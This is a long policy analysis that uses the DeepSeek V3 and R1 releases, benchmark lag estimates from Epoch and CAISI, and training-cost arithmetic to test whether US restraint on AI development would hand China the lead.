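# The 2025 DeepSeek releases and the argument that US restraint on AI would help China

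## The restraint argument and the two DeepSeek models

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released two large language models, DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. On the tests DeepSeek published, V3 came close to the leading American chatbots of 2024. R1 roughly matched o1, which the American company OpenAI had shown only four months before. DeepSeek let anyone download both of its models. American investors, officials and researchers took the releases as a sign of how far China had come, and many immediately began discussing what the United States should do about its own AI industry.

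The restraint argument holds that if the United States slows or restricts its AI development, China will gain the advantage and nothing will become safer. People had been debating this for years before the 2025 DeepSeek releases. Race advocates hold that the US should move faster, or refuse limits on itself, to stay ahead of China. Restraint advocates hold that the US can or should accept limits on AI development, alone or by agreement with others. Both camps cited DeepSeek as evidence for their position.

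### Five premises

People tend to put the restraint argument in a single sentence, which hides how much has to be true for it to work. Two terms help in taking it apart. The frontier is the most capable AI models existing at a given date (the public frontier, if only released models count). The lag is the time between a US model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. The argument then needs five premises:

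1. China is close enough behind that a US slowdown would cost the United States the lead.
2. China can keep advancing with the chips it can get.
3. China's pace does not depend on America's.
4. China would not hold back itself.
5. Losing the lead is worse than the dangers that restraint would reduce.

A critic can reject any of these premises, and the conclusion depends on which one. Someone who rejects premise 1 thinks China lags far enough behind for the US to pause without losing its lead. Someone who rejects premise 4 thinks a deal with Beijing is possible, and someone who rejects premise 5 would slow down even if that meant coming second.

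Premise 2 is about hardware. Developers need advanced chips to supply training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since October 2022 the US has used export controls to limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If the controls work, China falls further behind even if US developers don't speed up, which gives the US more time to be cautious.

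Premise 3 matters because the more Chinese developers depend on American work, the less an American delay shrinks the lead. Suppose China is nine months behind and American developers take three months longer than planned over their next model. If the delay doesn't slow Chinese developers, the lead shrinks to six months. If they depend on American work so heavily that they lose two of those three months as well, it shrinks only to eight.

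The argument also depends on a step before premise 1, that regulation impedes innovation. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter on China's place in US AI policy, separates this question from whether the American lead is large enough. Some regulation may not impede innovation. A law that made companies publish their safety tests might take some staff time without delaying their work at all, and the restraint argument gives little reason to oppose a law like that.

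### The argument before 2025

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins its history in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned senators that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress." A year later, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

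The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the bluntest version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He dismissed outright four of five commonly cited dangers of AI and accepted the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He said the single greatest risk was that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. His remedy was to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can", which he likened to Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union.

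The essay covers the five premises unevenly. Andreessen asserted premise 4, describing a Communist Party that sees AI as a tool of population control and intends to spread it abroad. He relied heavily on premise 5, which was easy for him to accept because he had already dismissed most of the dangers that would count against it. He did not estimate the lag or ask whether China's progress depended on America's. He came closest to premise 2 when he told people who wanted to ban AI that it is only "math and code" and so the easiest material in the world to obtain, which leaves out the chips. These gaps don't seem to have hurt the argument in Washington. Andreessen said the following month that his policy conversations there "go very differently" once China comes up, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*.

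Three China specialists, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding (2023), answered the argument the same year in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, disputing the premises Andreessen had skipped. They agreed that it would be bad for the US to cripple its own industry while Chinese firms flourished, but denied that this was likely. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were "at least two or three years behind" the American state of the art, perhaps more, and their own estimate was "years, not months."

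Some of Toner, Xiao and Ding's evidence was about hype. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model released in 2021, had impressed the press with ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. The Chinese search company Baidu launched its competitor to ChatGPT with prerecorded demonstrations. Toner, Xiao and Ding also found 17 Chinese language models built with chips from the American company Nvidia and three built with Chinese chips.

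They also argued that Chinese developers relied on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad, so if innovation elsewhere slowed, China's would probably slow too. This argument directly contradicts premise 3, and it could hold even if the gap turned out to be small.

The estimate of two or three years described 2023, and it could have been accurate then even if it later went out of date. But the article also made a forecast. It said Americans should not be haunted by "the specter of an imminent Chinese surge" in language models, though it allowed that Chinese AI might yet turn a corner. Such confidence was common. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the conventional wisdom before R1 was that Washington had a decisive advantage because American firms could afford enormous amounts of computing and export controls kept the best chips from China. Dean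 Ball (2025) recalled in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that when OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, many observers assumed its method was years ahead of any foreign rival's. If a two-year lag had still held for that kind of model, the Chinese equivalent would have arrived in late 2026.

### The two models and the market

DeepSeek was little known in the West, but it grew out of a well-resourced hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund, High-Flyer, in 2015 to trade with machine learning. By mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, all large technology firms, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with no outside money. Ball dates the founding to May, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* dates it to July.

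The blogger Simon Willison (2024) noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that V3's files had appeared without documentation the day before the paper did. V3 is a general-purpose chatbot model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are used for any given fragment of text, which saves a great deal of computing. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company rated it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

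R1 is a reasoning model, which means it was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers started from the V3 base model and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the known solution or ran the code against tests. Training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on problems from the AIME, an advanced mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

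That first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought. DeepSeek fixed this with several thousand example conversations and further rounds of training, producing R1. It had already released a smaller, early version of R1 in November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That was about two months after OpenAI showed o1.

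In its release note for R1, DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". Ball judged that R1 matched o1 or came close on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming, at a price to users 27 times lower. DeepSeek also released the model with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. American companies other than Meta had mostly stopped doing this with their best models. R1 roughly matched the best models available to the public, but it did not match o3, o1's successor, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released.

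DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. (Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, gives the date as 1 January, but DeepSeek's own note gives 20 January.) According to Ball, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store by 26 January, just ahead of ChatGPT. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Shares in other chip companies also fell, by over 19% at Broadcom and more than 15% at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek* (2025).

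That Monday's crash reflected investors' worries about profits and future chip sales rather than an assessment of China's progress. Michael Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a collection of views from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), explained the fear that if a newcomer could imitate the giants with lesser chips, then Nvidia and the whole American AI industry were overvalued. The V3 paper had made the low training cost public a month earlier, so sudden attention explains much of the crash's timing. Share prices partly recovered within the week.

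### What the releases could test

Premises 1 to 3 are about what Chinese developers can do and how they do it, so the DeepSeek models provide direct evidence on them. The models provide only weak evidence on premise 4 and cannot be used to test premise 5.

The main evidence for or against premise 1 is the length of China's lag. A Chinese model that matches a recent American one within months counts in favour. A gap of years would count against, and so would a match that holds on the benchmarks a company chose to publish but disappears on fresh tests. The first impression favoured race advocates. In Chilukuri, Beecher and colleagues' *Is China or the United States Winning the Race in AI Innovation?* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security wrote that R1 had "humbled those who predicted that China was years behind", though he noted that it trailed o3. Predictions of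 a lag of years had been wrong for this kind of model. However, a short lag does not establish premise 1 on its own, because "close enough" depends on how long a slowdown lasts. In 2026 CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* put the American lead at seven months. A one-month delay would leave most of that lead in place, but a one-year delay could erase it.

Premise 2 says that China can *keep* advancing, so a single model is awkward evidence for it. A run of strong models trained on chips that Chinese firms can still buy or make at home would support the premise. It would be weakened if DeepSeek had been relying on a stock of chips it could not replace. DeepSeek reported training V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip modified for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, so by the time V3 appeared, DeepSeek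 could no longer legally buy more of these chips. Rush Doshi, another of the CFR fellows in Froman's collection, saw two schools of thought forming within days. One held that DeepSeek had a covert supply of better chips and that future AI would need more computing power anyway. The other held that DeepSeek had shown it could cope with scarcity, which made the controls less effective than they looked.

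Whether premise 3 holds depends on where DeepSeek's methods came from. If DeepSeek invented techniques, or reached an ability before any American company, that would suggest it was setting its own pace. If it mainly reproduced what American companies had already shown to be possible, or trained on the outputs of their models, that would suggest it was moving in their slipstream. The early evidence was mixed. OpenAI had not published how o1 worked, so DeepSeek had to find a method for itself, and Ball concluded that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". But OpenAI had already shown that such a method existed. Michael Horowitz, also at CFR, concluded that moving first may bring only a limited advantage when a rival can build on existing models.

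This makes it hard to use DeepSeek to settle the whole argument. A skilful follower lags less, which supports premise 1, but still needs somebody to follow, which weakens premise 3. A race advocate who cites R1 to show that China is right behind strengthens premise 1, but then weakens premise 3 by complaining that DeepSeek copied OpenAI.

Premise 4 concerns what the Chinese government would do if the US held back or offered a deal. DeepSeek is a private company funded by a hedge fund, and its ambitions are poor evidence of Beijing's. A commenter made this point under *Why were we wrong about China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collected failed predictions about Chinese AI. The commenter argued that some American companies were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), but this did not mean the United States as a state was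 doing so, and the same was true of China. The releases did attract the Chinese leadership's attention, and Liang was among the executives who met Xi Jinping on 17 February 2025.

A state drive to pool the country's computing power, or China's response to a serious proposal for mutual limits, would be better evidence on premise 4. Transformer found no sign of such a drive, and no mention of artificial general intelligence in AI+, the Chinese government's main AI plan. Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out in 2023 that China already regulated AI more strictly than the US did. That shows Beijing is willing to burden its own companies, but the rules they described mostly restrict what chatbots say, and a government could impose them while still wanting the most powerful models as soon as possible.

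Premise 5 is a comparison of two harms and does not depend on benchmark scores. People with very different views of AI's dangers accept it. Andreessen does, though he thinks most of those dangers are imaginary. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, has also warned that China could surpass the US economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

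## How far behind the frontier China was

Testing premise 1, that China is close behind, requires an estimate of the gap in months, and estimates vary widely. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, one analyst got about six weeks from one public index and about five months from another. Some of the spread comes from weak tests, and much of it comes from people using "the gap" to mean different things.

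### Three measures of lag

The most common measure, the look-back lag, is how long before a new Chinese model a US model with the same score came out. The catch-up time is how long it takes for any Chinese model to match a particular US model. The unreleased lead is the gap between the best Chinese models and the models US companies have built but not yet released.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, makes the same distinction between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because the time China will take to match a US model can only be forecast until it does.

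If both countries improved at the same steady rate, the look-back lag and the catch-up time would be equal. They differ because progress is uneven. A Chinese model can fall between two recent American ones in capability, which makes the lag look short, and then half a year can pass before another Chinese model improves on it.

The lead in unreleased models matters most to anyone worried about which country will first have a dangerous capability. It is also the hardest to measure, because companies rarely publish scores for models they haven't released.

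### How the Epoch index works

Converting benchmark scores into a gap in months requires a single scale that covers models from different years. One benchmark isn't enough, because new models get nearly everything right on old tests and old models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

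The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who have answered different exam questions. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, s, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability rises. The predicted score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

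Epoch fits all these numbers together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. A model doesn't need a score on every test. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to a little less than a month. Epoch's error ranges are often about two points either way, so a lag calculated from ECI can easily be off by a month or two. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results come in, which shifts old scores slightly, so scores are only comparable within one snapshot. The scores below come from the snapshot of 1 September 2026, and the dates and lags are calculated from them.

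### R1 against o1

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
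| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |

Only the science questions show much of a difference. Going by this table alone, R1's look-back lag was about a month.

R1 compares less well on ECI, where it scores 139.7. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, and o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, scores 136.6. A straight line between the two American models' scores, plotted by release date, reaches R1's score at the end of October 2024, 81 days before R1 came out.

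The straight line is an approximation, since no US company released a model with that score in October. Without it, we know only that R1 scored higher than a four-month-old US model and lower than a one-month-old one. Given R1's error range of 137.3 to 140.8, the lag could be anywhere from two to four months.

China took longer to catch up with o1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.0, just short of o1. The Chinese company Alibaba caught up on 25 July 2025, seven months after o1's release, with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 144.8. In its own comparison of the two countries, Epoch treats models within one point of each other as equal. By that rule, the May update had already matched o1 after five months.

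OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, and released it the following April. It scores 147.1. The first Chinese model to score higher was Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026. That was nine months after o3's release, or thirteen months after its announcement if the version OpenAI showed in December was as good as the one it later sold. China's lag at the time of R1's release could therefore be one, three, seven or thirteen months, depending on the measure.

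Dario Amodei gave a longer estimate for V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written just after R1's release. He judged that V3 came close to US models 7 to 10 months older. He compared it with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counted from that model's training, 9 to 12 months earlier. Counted from its release, Sonnet was only six months older than V3, and V3 scores higher on ECI, 133.1 to 130. Amodei thought Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, which a pooled index could miss. But he was comparing his company's product with a competitor's, in an essay that argued for keeping and tightening export controls.

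Amodei rated R1 more favorably. He thought it had reached results similar to o1's, but he didn't expect this to last. Companies were still spending very little on reinforcement learning, so anyone with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. He thought fewer companies would be able to keep up once spending grew.

### The lag after R1

Later ECI scores allow a rough check of that forecast. The table lists each US model that set a new record on the index, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro, and the first Chinese model to outscore it.

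| US model | Release | ECI | First Chinese model above it | Release | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | Jan 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | Jul 2025 | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | Jul 2025 | 3.8 months |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | Jan 2026 | 9.4 months |
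| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | Jan 2026 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | Apr 2026 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | Apr 2026 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Jul 2026 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Jul 2026 | 5.3 months |
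| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | none by 1 September 2026 | | over 5.9 months |

The ten completed waits for a Chinese model to catch up average six and a half months. Individual rows are uncertain. For example, Qwen3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro by about a tenth of a point, far less than the error in either score. The longest waits were for the models OpenAI released between April and August 2025, which fits Amodei's view that the easy period would end. After that, the waits mostly got shorter again, which he did not predict.

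Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The fourteen-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

Epoch calculates the lag for every day, including the long stretches between releases, which raises the average. The lag grows by a day each day that no Chinese developer improves on the country's best model. R1 was less than three months behind when it came out. In late May 2025, just before its update, it was still China's top model on the index, and the lag had reached nearly seven months. Press coverage clusters around release days, when the lag is shortest.

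The estimated gap also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, four months behind the best closed ones. It used a generous test, counting an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap was six months. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

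### The US government's tests

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and the newer V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI's detailed scores show that DeepSeek's models were close to the frontier at answering questions but much further behind at carrying out long tasks with tools. V3.1 and GPT-5, released two weeks apart, scored 89.0% and 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, but 40.0% and 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The original R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro and 16.7% on Cybench. CAISI published these scores again that December beside those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

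These tests also show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. CAISI gave R1 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek had reported. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it gave R1 72.6%, slightly more than DeepSeek had. Science questions take little setup, but to fix software a model needs tools, instructions and a limit on how much text it may produce, and testers choose these differently. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for this reason.

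By 2026 CAISI was estimating the lag in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released on 24 April, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method is a simpler relative of Epoch's and works on individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

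A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI uses no slope parameter, so it assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. It gave equal weight to five subjects (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a subject.

CAISI reports the results on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before V4, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about twelve, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. Among US models, V4 most resembled GPT-5, from August 2025, and the eight-month figure is based on that comparison.

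DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March 2026. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and V4 fell behind mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
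| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Epoch's ECI supports CAISI's figure. V4 scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, and the same interpolation used for R1 gives a lag of nine months. Epoch is not part of the US government and uses a different method, so the agreement makes the figure somewhat more credible.

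Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored higher on ECI, and its 151.0 gives a lag of six months. DeepSeek's lag had grown from three months with R1 to nine with V4, and its August 2026 update of V4 Pro was still about eight months behind. By then, DeepSeek's models were a poor guide to China's overall progress.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, was the next model to set off that argument. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those three American models had been out for seven weeks. K3 ranked third on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

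scaling01 calculated K3's look-back lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months, or about three months using fitted trend lines. On a preliminary ECI score it was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six using trend lines. Epoch's fuller score in September, 157.3, gives five months by interpolation.

The indexes differ because they emphasize different skills. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at those. ECI also includes tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included no hacking tests and little serious mathematics.

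K3 did worst on hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, used ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models were able to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 could not do so in any. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, although K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

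A gap of 44 percentage points may represent a fairly short lag in time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from two weeks earlier, two American models from April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 41% and 57% on ExploitBench. The two sets of runs are not perfectly comparable (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other), but American models had clearly gained much of those 44 points within a few months.

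UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute cautioned that the narrower gap did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

Mythos Preview is also the clearest example since o3 of a lead held in an unreleased model. Anthropic's staff had a version of it from 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got access on 7 April, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on ECI, so K3 was still behind almost five months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. Extending the trends, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach 161 between late December 2026 and March 2027, roughly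 9 to 11 months after the April launch. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, which would make the true gap smaller, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers could have prepared for the test. They can tune a model to public benchmarks, even if only by keeping the training choices that raise its scores, and distillation (training on another model's outputs) may also raise them. Held-out tests are harder to prepare for because their questions stay secret. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so its figures may understate the gap.

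GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, shows how much the estimated gap can depend on the tests used. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it a month or two behind. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Over its whole set of tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best US model on each of three public mathematics tests, but all the models score above roughly 95% on those tests, so they can no longer be used to tell the models apart.

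Held-out tests also have problems, because outsiders cannot check the questions and a tester may fail to get the best out of an unfamiliar model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underrates open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Effects of this size could reduce the measured lag somewhat, but they seem too small to explain the gap between 42% and 61%.

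The smallest gaps reported in the press are percentages. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. A falling percentage on the same leaderboard suggests that China is catching up, but none of these figures measures how far behind it is in time.

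Stanford's figure compares ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage lead would shrink even though no model had changed. With ratings around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Comparing ECI scores by percentage in the same way would make GPT-5 only 19% better than GPT-4, which is 29 months older.

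Many of the organizations publishing these numbers have a stake in the results. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot sell models. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and when it published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's measurements are less one-sided than his statement. Its lags of six and eight months are close to those in Epoch's data, and it also reported that V4 cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

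Together, CAISI's and Epoch's estimates put the best Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 roughly five to eight months behind the public frontier. These estimates rule out both the multi-year lag that many experts assumed in 2023 and the near-parity that developers' own benchmarks suggest. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for a long US slowdown but doubtful for a short one.

It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed or widened since then. In mid-September 2026, the headline on a wire story, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), described China as closing the gap. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would be a setback after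 Kimi K3 but not unprecedented, since China took about that long to pass o3.

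## What the models cost to train

DeepSeek's short lag worried Americans more because the company seemed to have achieved it so cheaply. If less than $6 million is enough to train a model close to the frontier, export controls can hardly stop Chinese developers (premise 2), and American companies' wealth does little to protect their lead. DeepSeek's figure is probably about right for the single training run it covers, but that run was a small part of the company's spending. The best American comparison suggests that DeepSeek's model was several times cheaper to train, not hundreds of times cheaper.

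### Where the $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek counts training cost in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Most of the cost is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company put the cost of each trillion at 180,000 GPU-hours, and the rest is arithmetic:

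| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (180,000 × 14.8) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (turning it into a chatbot) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and pre-training took about 54 days. The $2 per chip per hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so $5.576 million is roughly what somebody else would have paid to rent the same chips for the same time.

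Outsiders can check the total with a standard rule of thumb, which is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model reads the token, and the other four when the training program works backward through the model to adjust it. Only the parameters in use for a given token count, and V3 uses 37 billion at a time:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

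That is about 340 trillion calculations per second for each chip, averaged over the GPU-hours of pre-training. This speed is ordinary; Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, assumes 300 trillion when estimating what models cost. So DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips to do this run in the time it reported.

Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the check relies on DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens. Amodei pointed out that outsiders can't verify that figure, but accepted it anyway. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million, which is still cheap.

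### How V3's design saves compute

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers fitted each design decision to the limits of their hardware. Much of the cost saving came from four techniques. Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic mainly make training cheaper, latent attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, and multi-token prediction helps a little with both.

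**Mixture of experts.** In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers have 256 of these experts, plus one more that handles every token. For each token, the model scores the 256 and uses the eight with the highest scores, so V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as much computation per token, but it would probably be more capable, so the real saving is smaller.

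One of the technique's two well-known problems is that a few popular experts can end up with most of the work while chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually penalize the model for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and slightly raised those of underused ones after every training step. The adjustment affects which experts the model picks but not how much weight it gives to their output.

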